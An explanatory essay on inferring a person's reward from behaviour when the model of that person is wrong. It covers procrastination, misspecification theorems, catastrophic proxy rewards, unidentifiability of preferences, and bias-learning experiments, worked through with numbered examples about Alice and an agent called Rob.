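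The value of asking about the tiles depends on how often Alice is right. Suppose Rob starts at even odds, knows how accurate she is, and then takes whichever route looks better.

| How often Alice judges the tiles correctly | Expected value if Rob asks first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 9.5 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 55% or less (down to pure guessing) | 6 |

Rob expects 6 points if it doesn't ask Alice. Asking her adds 4.5 points if she always judges correctly, but nothing if she is right 55% of the time, because her answer would then be too weak as evidence to change Rob's choice. Alice can probably tell whether tiles are dry, but she may do no better than chance at judging a plan she can't follow or one whose effects will take decades to appear.

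Rob could break such a plan into smaller questions that she can answer, much as Mindermann and colleagues let a designer adjust one or two weights at a time while the agent holds the rest fixed. That works if the plan's value is the sum of parts she understands. If the value depends on how the parts combine, Rob may not learn whether she would want the result, even if all her answers are correct.

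## How much harm a slightly wrong model of the designer can do

Even when Alice's choices carry information, Rob can misread them. Nobody can describe exactly how a person turns wishes into actions, so every designer model is at least a little wrong. This leads to disaster only if the model's error causes a serious error in the inferred reward and an agent pursuing that reward finds something terrible that scores well. People who worry about narrow margins usually treat these conditions as one, but the evidence for each is different, and a proof about one doesn't settle the other.

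### A person who puts things off

Steinhardt and Evans show how one ordinary human weakness can mislead an agent. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work. She later receives a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay, or nothing if she misses the deadline. The agent sees whether she works or relaxes each day and tries to infer R.

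A rational Alice would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. The agent modeled Alice as rational, with an unknown amount of random noise in her choices. After watching her relax for six days, the agent was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning the paper wasn't worth the effort to her.

An agent starts at even odds on whether Alice wants to finish the paper, then sees her wait six days in a row. If she wants to finish it, starting today is slightly better than starting tomorrow, so on this model she has at most an even chance of waiting each day and at most a 1 in 64 chance of waiting all six. If she doesn't want to finish it and her choices contain little noise, she waits every day. By this rough calculation, the agent would be at least 98% sure that she doesn't want to finish it.

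Alice then writes the paper on the last possible day, as people often do with things that matter to them. The agent's model can't explain this well, so the agent attributes all nine days of her behavior to noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began.

Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give far more weight to whatever is close in time. If working tomorrow always seems half as unpleasant to Alice as working today, she will keep putting the work off until the last day. An agent with this model never became confident that she didn't care. It saw the same nine choices as the other agent, and the gap between their conclusions would have been wider with a longer deadline.

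False assumptions about what people know cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an agent that assumes she knew it was closed may conclude that she wanted a walk. If she often resets passwords she has forgotten, an agent that assumes she remembers them may conclude that she likes resetting them.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Testing how well the agent predicts what people do may not catch such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but minor errors about how she pursues it can bring its accuracy below 99%.

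The same thing can happen under Bayes' rule, which uses probabilities instead of counting correct predictions. Suppose the wrong model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, and so gives what she does on the last day only 1%, while the model with the right goal is slightly wrong about her daily routine and gives each day's action 90%. The evidence then favours the wrong model by about 139 to 1. The model with the right goal is favoured only if it gives each day's action more than about 94.6%.

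An agent that accepted the wrong model would expect her to continue the boring task even if someone offered her a shortcut to the goal. One reply is that the details of her work would reveal the goal, because people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not decisive. They point out that linguists expected language models built around the tree structure of sentences to predict text better than models that treated a sentence as a sequence of words, but the sequence models did better.

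### Which errors the usual models tolerate

Examples like these show that small errors can be serious, but they don't show which ones are. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out exactly for the three most common models of how people act. They assume that the agent has unlimited data on what a person does, and settles on a reward that would produce this behaviour if the agent's model of the person were right.

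The inferred reward can be judged by two standards. The looser one requires the same behaviour to be best under both the inferred reward and the true reward. The stricter one requires both rewards to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

| What the agent assumes about the person | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| She always acts optimally | None | None (even a correct model can't recover the ranking) |
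| She follows the exponential rule | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| She maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions (maximum causal entropy) | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The exponential rule here applies to single actions, whereas Alice's formula applies it to whole proxies. The middle row is still encouraging. Someone who takes the best route 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random doesn't follow the exponential rule, but an agent that assumed she did would still correctly learn which behaviour is best. The procrastinating Alice fails the condition in the table, because on each of the first eight days she is most likely to wait even though working is best. An agent that assumes the rule can therefore tolerate many mistakes, provided that they don't consistently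 push her towards the wrong action.

None of the three models tolerates a mistake about how much a person discounts the future or how her actions change the world. The result for discounting surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers typically choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

A wrong discount rate can lead Rob to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a reward gives Alice 900 points for stepping onto a side path and takes away 1,000 on the next step. If Rob assumes she values next-step points at 90% of their face value, the gain and loss cancel, so Rob could settle on this reward after watching her treat the path as neutral. But if she actually values them at 95%, the reward gives the path a net loss of 50 points when it should be zero. Multiplying both amounts by 100 would raise the error to 5,000 points.

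A mistake about the ground can be just as bad. Alice is walking on ice, where a step to the right is equally likely to land her on the square directly to her right or on either of the two squares diagonally to her right. She dislikes the direct square (−1) and likes the diagonal ones (+2 each), so a step to the right is worth 1 point on average, and she keeps going right. If Rob thinks the ground is dry, it will conclude that she likes the squares directly to her right, and on dry ground it would then choose exactly the squares she dislikes.

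An almost correct reward fails these tests just as a completely wrong one does. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to lead to a nearly correct reward. Their second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviours the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. But they proved that an error in the discount rate or in the assumptions about how actions change the world, however small, can make the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be.

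Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the ranking. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee acts almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee to tea, so a small unmodelled habit can make an agent mistake one preference for the other. The same mistake can happen when more is at stake, with rewards that contain very large numbers, if most of those numbers cancel out like the payments on the side path.

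All these theorems are about guarantees, which a single bad pair of rewards can break. A sensible prior would assign very little probability to a reward that gives 90,000 points for one step and takes them back on the next. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards can rule out such pairs, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

### When a small error stays small

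*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It also includes a worst-case result, in which a small bias in behaviour, chosen to do as much damage as possible, makes the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But it identifies a condition under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If that condition holds, a more accurate model of the person reliably leads to a more accurate reward.

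The condition is called strong log-concavity. Each candidate reward can be scored by how well it explains Alice's behaviour, using the average log probability that Rob's model gives to her actions if that candidate is her reward. With plenty of data, Rob settles on the candidate with the highest score. Strong log-concavity means that a graph of the scores has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least c in every direction, so a candidate at distance d from the peak scores at least (c/2) × d² below it.

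The true reward can't lie far below the peak if Rob's model is nearly right. Let D be the average log-probability that Rob's model loses compared with a perfect model of Alice, when both use the true reward. No model can explain her behaviour better on average than the perfect one, so the true reward lies at most D below the peak. Putting the two facts together gives

distance² ≤ (2/c) × D

where the distance is between the true weights and the ones Rob infers. How much protection this gives depends on c, which measures how sharply the evidence picks out one reward.

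A small example shows how much c can vary. Alice doesn't care about gravel, so its true weight is 0. She often chooses between two routes that are identical except that the left one has more gravel, and a habit of veering left makes her take it 51% of the time. Rob doesn't know about the habit and uses the exponential rule with β = 1. Rob has seen enough of her choices to know the 51% figure exactly.

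| Extra gravel on the left route | Curvature c near the true weight | Weight Rob infers for gravel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000025 | 40 |

Alice behaves the same way in every row, and Rob's model of her is wrong by the same small amount. When the routes differ a lot, Rob's mistake about gravel is negligible. When they hardly differ, he can explain why she takes the left one even slightly more often only by inferring that she loves gravel enormously. The rows illustrate both results that Hong and colleagues proved. The error is small as long as c is reasonably large, but it grows without limit as c approaches zero.

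Hong and colleagues also tested the theory on control tasks, using simulated behaviour and data from people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the results supported it. Skalse and Abate have three objections to the analysis. First, distance between weights can be misleading, because two rewards with tiny weights of opposite sign are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Second, the theory assumes that one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. Third, Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity should hold in typical cases.

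The gravel example suggests that the condition is most plausible for things that people's everyday choices strongly affect. It fails for features missing from training, where c is zero and the bound allows an error of any size.

In an assistance game, the robot can also be wrong about whether the human is trying to teach it. In a 2018 experiment, a human player and a robot had to prepare a recipe that only the human knew. They succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught deliberately, as the robot expected. When the human didn't, success fell to about 70% in one case and 40% in another. That is a large drop for a mistake about one aspect of behaviour, though the task was low-stakes.

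### What a capable agent does with a slightly wrong reward

An agent with more options can do more harm with the same error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied this with a model in which human value depends on several attributes and the proxy reward leaves some out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which every proxy that omits even one attribute leads to catastrophe.

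The reason is easiest to see when the attributes compete for a limited resource. Alice has 12 litres of water a day for her lawn, flowers, vegetables and pond. She values each at the natural logarithm of the litres it gets, so an extra litre matters most to her wherever there is least water. Her proxy omits the pond. Rob gradually moves water from the pond to the other three, which share it equally.

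| Litres left for the pond | Proxy score | True value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.08 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 4.39 |
| 0.5 | 4.03 | 3.34 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | −0.45 |

At first Rob does some good, because the pond had more than its share. After that, each gain on the proxy makes Alice worse off. Taking the last half litre raises the proxy score by only 0.13 but leaves her almost 4 points worse off, and her loss grows without limit as the pond dries up. A less capable Rob that could move only 3 litres would have stopped at the best point. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result in their own model, where limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

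Sven Neth reviewed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in 2026. According to Cross and colleagues, he found it insightful but thought it considered too few kinds of proxy. He thought it was equally worth studying proxies that take account of every attribute but are simpler than what people value.

His point is especially relevant to reward inference because an agent that averages over a posterior will rarely give an attribute a weight of exactly zero, as long as some of its candidates include that attribute. If Rob gives the pond a tenth of the weight it deserves, Rob leaves 0.39 litres for the pond, and the garden is worth 3.11 to Alice. She could have had 4.39, but the pond survives. In this garden, badly underestimating an attribute does far less damage than leaving it out.

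Small errors may do more harm under other values. Cross and colleagues built a similar model to answer Neth's objection, and found a condition under which a reward can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute people care about.

### One wrong value at a railway junction

Cross and colleagues also ask how closely an agent's values must match people's before its designers can rule out catastrophe. They imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its values are close enough to human ones, and then deploy it. As the agent grows more powerful, it becomes more likely to bring about the states it values most. They call its values catastrophic if this growth in power drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever state the world starts in and whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

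In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. Sending one round a bend causes a delay, and sending both round causes a crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
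| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it prefers the fourth, which crashes the trains, to the other three. How often it causes a crash depends on how hard it optimises. One method Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each setting's starting probability by e^(k × the setting's value to the agent), where k is the agent's power, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50.

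They prove that in a world with a finite number of states, none of which people consider perfect, catastrophic values can pass the researchers' check whenever the check allows the agent to be wrong about even one state. The table illustrates the idea of the proof, which is to give the worst state the highest possible score. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still have catastrophic values.

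The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect. The agent's values are then catastrophic only if they undervalue every perfect state as well as overvaluing a terrible one. If half of all states were perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about more than half of all states. So a lot depends on whether human values have a point at which things are good enough. But Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous world, where the check ignores small differences in value, catastrophic values can pass the check however strict it is.

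### Whether inference would pick such a reward

These theorems show that catastrophic rewards exist close to the true one, but not that an agent inferring its reward would choose one of them. If Rob misjudged one of the four railway settings, picked at random, and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, it would rate the crash highest only one time in forty. A deliberate search for the most damaging error will find it, but Rob's errors come from its prior and its model of Alice, and the theorems give no reason to expect those errors to favour crashes.

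Marklund and colleagues come closer to showing that catastrophe is likely. In their model, the proxy is a random approximation of the true reward, rather than one chosen to do damage, and its accuracy is limited by how much information the designer supplies. A million yes-or-no answers, for instance, can supply at most a million bits. They also assume that almost all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, so a powerful agent maximising an arbitrary reward would usually end up with one of these. Under these assumptions, too little information normally leads to catastrophe. How far this applies to reward inference depends on how much people's words and actions reveal about the outcomes a powerful agent could bring about.

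Designers can also reduce the harm from an error they haven't found by making the agent optimise less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantiliser, which picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose an agent controls 20 switches and wrongly gives the highest score to one disastrous setting. If it always takes the highest-scoring option, it will choose that setting. If it picks at random from the top 1%, the chance is about one in 10,000, but people usually get a slightly worse setting than the best one.

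Rohin Shah's reply to the narrow-margin worry is that people have given abundant evidence against outcomes such as murder. The same reply applies to train crashes. The railway agent would have to overlook signals, timetables, accident inquiries and the behaviour of every train driver to conclude that people like crashes. In terms of the gravel example, crashes and murder belong in the top row because people's everyday choices affect them so much. An unmodelled habit there shifts the inferred weight by only a few hundredths of a point. An agent that got murder wrong would need a model of people that was wrong about nearly everything they do, which is more than a slight error.

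Unfamiliar futures, where Shah's reply is weaker, belong nearer the bottom row. Evidence about long-term aims is incomplete even for ordinary life. Steinhardt and Evans note that most records of behaviour are short snapshots of many different people. Even a website with years of data on one student's reading probably won't record the exam she was reading for or the job it led to. In his introduction to their post, Shah observes that these gaps wouldn't be a problem for an agent that knew what a person would do in every situation. But no real agent will have data on what people do in situations nobody has faced.

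The imbalance also affects which plan a capable agent chooses. Once it has rejected every plan that involves killing, slavery or pain, the remaining plans will differ mainly in ways that people have said little about, so its choice will depend on its least reliable weights.

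## Whether more evidence corrects a wrong model of the designer

An agent that works among people for years will see far more of their behaviour than its training data contained, but this evidence won't necessarily correct its mistakes about them. In an earlier example, fourteen pieces of evidence overcame Rob's bad prior only because Rob was right about how Alice produces the evidence. If Rob is wrong about that, more evidence can make it surer of the wrong reward.

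Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no candidate is correct, the posterior ends up, under certain conditions, within a particular set of candidates. That set may have more than one member, and the posterior may never settle on one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a very general class of models that the posterior concentrates around the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, meaning those that lose the least log probability per observation compared with a perfect model. The agent therefore ends up believing the candidates that predict best, which may still be wrong about the reward if every candidate is wrong about something.

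Suppose Rob considers two rewards, and every proxy Alice writes favours one or the other. Rob assumes that designers favour their true reward 90% of the time. In fact, Alice has a habit that makes her favour the wrong one 60% of the time. Rob starts at even odds, and each proxy multiplies the odds of the reward it favours by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1). After ten proxies, six favouring the wrong reward and four the true one, the odds are 9^6 / 9^4, or 81 to 1, for the wrong reward.

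| Proxies | Split | Odds for the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 81 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 to 8 | 6,561 to 1 |
| 50 | 30 to 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 12 quintillion to 1 |

Neither candidate reward predicts Alice's proxies well. Rob would expect 90% of them to favour the wrong reward if it were correct, and 10% if the true reward were. The actual figure is 60%, which is closer to 90%. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of misfit Kleijn and van der Vaart use, the wrong reward is off by 0.31 nats per proxy and the true one by 0.75.

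If Alice's habit made her favour each reward half the time, Rob's odds would never settle. In more than a third of runs of 100 proxies, the split would be 55 to 45 or wider, which is enough for Rob to favour one reward over the other by billions to one. More proxies could later make Rob just as sure of the other reward.

Rob could notice that something is wrong, because under either candidate a split as even as 60 to 40 has a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Bayes' rule alone doesn't reveal the problem, since it only compares the candidates with each other, but a programmer can add a separate test of how well the best one fits the data. The test would show that Rob needs a different model of Alice, but not which one.

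### Learning how the designer errs

A clever agent might learn the designer model along with the reward. Suppose Rob treats Alice's accuracy as unknown and allows any figure from 0 to 100%. Rob soon learns that 60% of her proxies favour the second reward. But we would expect the same 60% whether the second reward is true and she is right 60% of the time, or the first is true and she is right 40% of the time. However many proxies she writes, Rob can't tell which is the case. If Rob's programmers assume that designers are right more often than not, Rob becomes certain of the second reward, which is wrong. If they treat high and low accuracy as equally likely, Rob stays at even odds.

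A wider model helps when it includes the right weakness, as it did for the agent that allowed for Alice's procrastination. In that case, somebody had already identified the weakness and described it mathematically.

In Christiano's "easy goal inference problem", an agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants, but Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

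Suppose Alice always waters her lawn at noon, when much of the water evaporates. The table of her behaviour lists this, but not whether she likes being outside at noon or has never thought about evaporation. An agent that copied her would water at noon too. To do better, an agent needs a model of her mistakes so it can decide which parts of her behaviour to correct. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano points out that perfectly accurate predictions of her behaviour would only let the agent imitate her perfectly.

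The table also shows what Alice would do after reading about evaporation. If she would switch to watering at dawn, that would not by itself show that noon was a mistake, because she might also switch to midnight after reading a persuasive horoscope. Somebody has to decide which text informed her and which misled her. Counting only true information helps, but people can reach different conclusions from the same facts if they learn them in a different order.

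Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes is good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

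Even deciding what counts as a choice involves such a judgement. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an agent that learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot punches back by reflex. Whether the punch is evidence about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the agent never observes. If the agent used standard software to label actions, it would adopt the assumptions about those processes built into the software.

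### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for preferences. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) equals that behaviour.

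Any reward can explain any behaviour. To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Then p(R) matches the observations whatever the reward R is.

Several other strange pairs fit too. In the training garden, Alice walks along the dirt path instead of crossing the lawn.

| What Alice wants | How she plans | What an agent would do for her |
|---|---|---|
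| To spare the grass | Well | Keep off the grass |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine | Anything |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She takes the best next step | Keep her doing what she does now |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She takes the worst next step | Stop her doing what she does now |
| To trample the grass | As badly as possible | Trample the grass |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The last pair reverses both parts of the first. A planner that tries to minimize the opposite reward behaves just like one that tries to maximize the original.

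They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the simplest pair that fits Alice's behaviour needs only a little more code to produce that behaviour, by running the pair's planner on its reward. A few more instructions turn her behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. For instance, the third row needs a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Each degenerate pair is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits her behaviour. The reversed pair is nearly as simple as the sensible one because it adds only two minus signs.

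These results hold for what they call reasonable programming languages, in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, but would first have to know which pair was sensible.

Here, no amount of evidence can make up for a program being even one bit longer than its rival, because the pairs predict the same behaviour from Alice in every situation. In the earlier case, a hundred pieces of evidence could make up for a difference of 100 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an existing theorem to show that, whatever an agent does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

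Their case against simplicity also depends on a conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to represent this effect as a bias and specify its size. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when someone argues with them.

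This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is also complicated, and the sensible pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would seem to rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since a "law" that lists every event also fits the data. So I treat the conjecture as open. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. If the sensible pair is shorter by five bits, a simplicity prior favours it by 32 to 1, and nothing Alice does can change those odds.

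In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why this matters more for preferences than for physics. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. This does no harm, because the two theories make the same predictions. But two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour can lead to vastly different worlds if an agent maximises the reward in each. A commenter gives the example of an agent that decides people want heroin, because those who try it want more, and treats other people's avoidance of it as a mistake.

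Other gaps are easier to fill. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if Rob knows exactly how Alice plans, her behaviour in one world determines her reward only up to a potential. Rob could give every square a number, add it to her reward when she arrives and subtract it when she leaves, with an adjustment for discounting, without changing her best route. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching optimal behaviour in enough different worlds can resolve this sort of ambiguity. If a person's rationality is unknown, however, watching them in more worlds won't necessarily resolve the ambiguity about their reward.

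Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They note that people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data.

### Experiments on learning biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this hope in simulation. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and produces behaviour. To infer an unknown reward, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's behaviour matched the demonstrator's.

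They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because a planner that always minimises its reward also satisfies it. So they tried two further assumptions:

- **The agent knows the true reward for some tasks.** It learns the planner from these tasks and then uses it on the others.
- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The agent starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

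The demonstrators were programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other two discounted hyperbolically, one with the foresight to avoid temptation and one without. Each of these six also had a version with random noise, making twelve in all. The agent saw 8,000 demonstrations. In the experiment with known rewards, it knew the reward for 7,000 of them.

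The researchers then planned with each inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward the plans earned. Agents that assumed perfect planning earned 67.0% of the maximum on average, and agents that assumed noisy planning earned 79.7%. Agents that learned the planner earned 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% when they assumed the planner was near-optimal. An agent that learned the planner and rewards together without either assumption earned 2.6%.

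Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because when the demonstrator was rational apart from random noise, the exact calculation earned only 8.7% while both learning methods earned over 90%.

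The results also support Christiano's point about predictive accuracy. After changing the walls, the researchers measured how often each agent predicted the perfect demonstrator's next move.

| How the agent modelled the planner | Moves predicted correctly | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned it with neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned it from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Calculated perfect planning exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

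Choosing the agent that best predicted the demonstrator's moves would have meant choosing one that had learned almost nothing about the reward, even though the worst predictor had learned it almost perfectly. Part of the reason is that several moves are often equally good, so an agent can know the goal without knowing which move the demonstrator will pick.

Real people are harder to learn from than these programs. Shah and colleagues warn that a person may have different biases in different tasks, but all their agents relied on biases staying the same across tasks. The known rewards are also easiest to supply for simple tasks, so an agent that learned Alice's biases in the garden would have to assume that she makes the same mistakes about city planning.

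Researchers have had more success when they know what kind of mistake to look for. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a bias even helps. A person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so her behaviour would reveal nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so an agent that knows she is optimistic can learn which one she prefers.

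*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) proves that an agent can in some cases identify people's exact preferences even when those people decide imperfectly. The result covers single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. If a doctor treats everyone whose chance of illness is above 20%, she considers a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer can learn this only from cases near her threshold, where the answer isn't obvious. The result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any planner, including one that always does its worst.

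More recent work still starts from a type of error chosen in advance. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers people's memory limits from their behaviour, but assumes that the agent already knows how the world works. The researchers think their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic, sophisticated agents.

### A thousand years for one bit

Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on biases, replies that a superintelligent agent might have billions of years in which to act. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion. He argues that it would therefore be worth spending a thousand years to learn a single bit about the reward if that bit had more than one chance in a million of doubling the value of everything afterwards. So an agent with this much to gain from learning wouldn't hurry to act on a guess.

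Shah makes this argument for an agent with a correct model. An agent with a wrong model may lose interest in learning while it is still mistaken. In the example of Alice's habit, 35 proxies that split 21 to 14 make the odds 4.8 million to 1 in favor of the wrong reward, so Rob gives the correct one less than one chance in a million. By Shah's own calculation, a thousand years of study would then no longer be worthwhile. The odds grow so fast that even a stake a million times larger would keep Rob studying for only a few dozen more proxies.

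An agent can also stop learning while it is still unsure. The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that an agent's caution comes from how much it expects to learn, which can be very little even when it is highly uncertain. For example, the Rob that didn't know Alice's accuracy gives two rewards equal odds, but knows that another thousand years of her proxies would not change those odds.

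According to the post, the amount an agent expects to learn while following its own plan falls to zero fairly quickly, so it needs a good grasp of the true reward by then. One reply in the discussion is that this grasp needn't be perfect, because a household robot can be useful without knowing the best cleaning schedule. That is reasonable for a robot whose mistakes are small, but it doesn't help one that has settled on the wrong reward.

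### What people can say in words

Alice could tell Rob what she wants. She could also explain her mistakes, for example by saying that she means to finish her paper but keeps putting it off. Behaviour alone rarely shows so clearly which actions reflect a goal and which reflect a failure to pursue it.

Ten proxies left Rob at 81 to 1 for the wrong reward. Suppose Alice then tells Rob ten times which reward she wants. She is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is unrelated to her habit, and Rob knows how reliable she is. Each statement therefore multiplies the odds for the reward she names by 4. Eight right statements and two wrong ones multiply the odds for the true reward by 4^6, or 4,096, which takes Rob from 81 to 1 against it to about 51 to 1 in favour.

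Explicit statements about values can correct a mistake that behaviour caused. But Rob will usually see much more behaviour than statements, and it still misreads the behaviour. If it sees two or more proxies for every statement, it will again favour the wrong reward in the long run. Programmers could tell Rob to give the designer's statements more weight, but then they would be correcting its model of her by hand.

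The designer's answers are also part of her behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. A planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants fits her answers perfectly. Assuming that people mostly mean what they say rules this out, and is probably the most plausible normative assumption available. But people's accounts of their own values can change even with the order of the questions, so an agent that chose the questions could influence the answers.

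### A prior broad enough to contain the truth

Some defenders of reward uncertainty reply that a prior as broad as the Solomonoff prior must contain the true reward, so they expect the agent to identify it from the evidence.

But each program in that prior only scores outcomes. Before anything Alice does can change a program's probability, Rob has to add a planner:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × [the sum, over every planner p, of P(p | R) × P(behaviour | R, p)]

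If the programmers supply a single planner, the sum has one term. The reward that predicts best with that planner becomes the most probable, as in the 81-to-1 example, even if the planner is wrong. If they allow every planner, each reward has at least one planner that fits Alice's behaviour perfectly. The result depends on P(p | R), the prior probability of each planner given the reward, and her behaviour can't correct that prior.

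Programmers can choose a limited family of planners, as Shah and colleagues did when they assumed that demonstrators were nearly optimal. The family has to include the way Alice actually plans and exclude planners that would make a wrong reward fit her behaviour equally well. A broad prior over rewards removes the risk of leaving out the true reward, but it doesn't help meet either requirement or help Rob recognise that reward.

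### Acting safely without finding the right theory

An agent might not need to identify the true reward if it avoided anything that would be harmful under any credible theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea with mathematical guarantees. They compare it to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only that member sees. But if the committee always accepts its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, it never underestimates the true risk.

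To keep wildly implausible theories off the committee, they rank theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory has at least a 1 − δ chance of never leaving the committee. The proof relies on 1 divided by the true theory's probability never rising on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

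All this depends on the true theory having some prior probability, as Bengio and colleagues stress. In Alice's case, a theory includes her habits as well as her reward. Rob had two theories with a prior of 50% each, so for a 95% guarantee α must be below 2.5%. If α is 2%, the theory with the true reward drops off the committee after the ten proxies, because its probability has fallen to 1 in 82, or 1.2%. The guarantee doesn't apply, because neither theory described her habit correctly. A smaller α would only delay the mistake.

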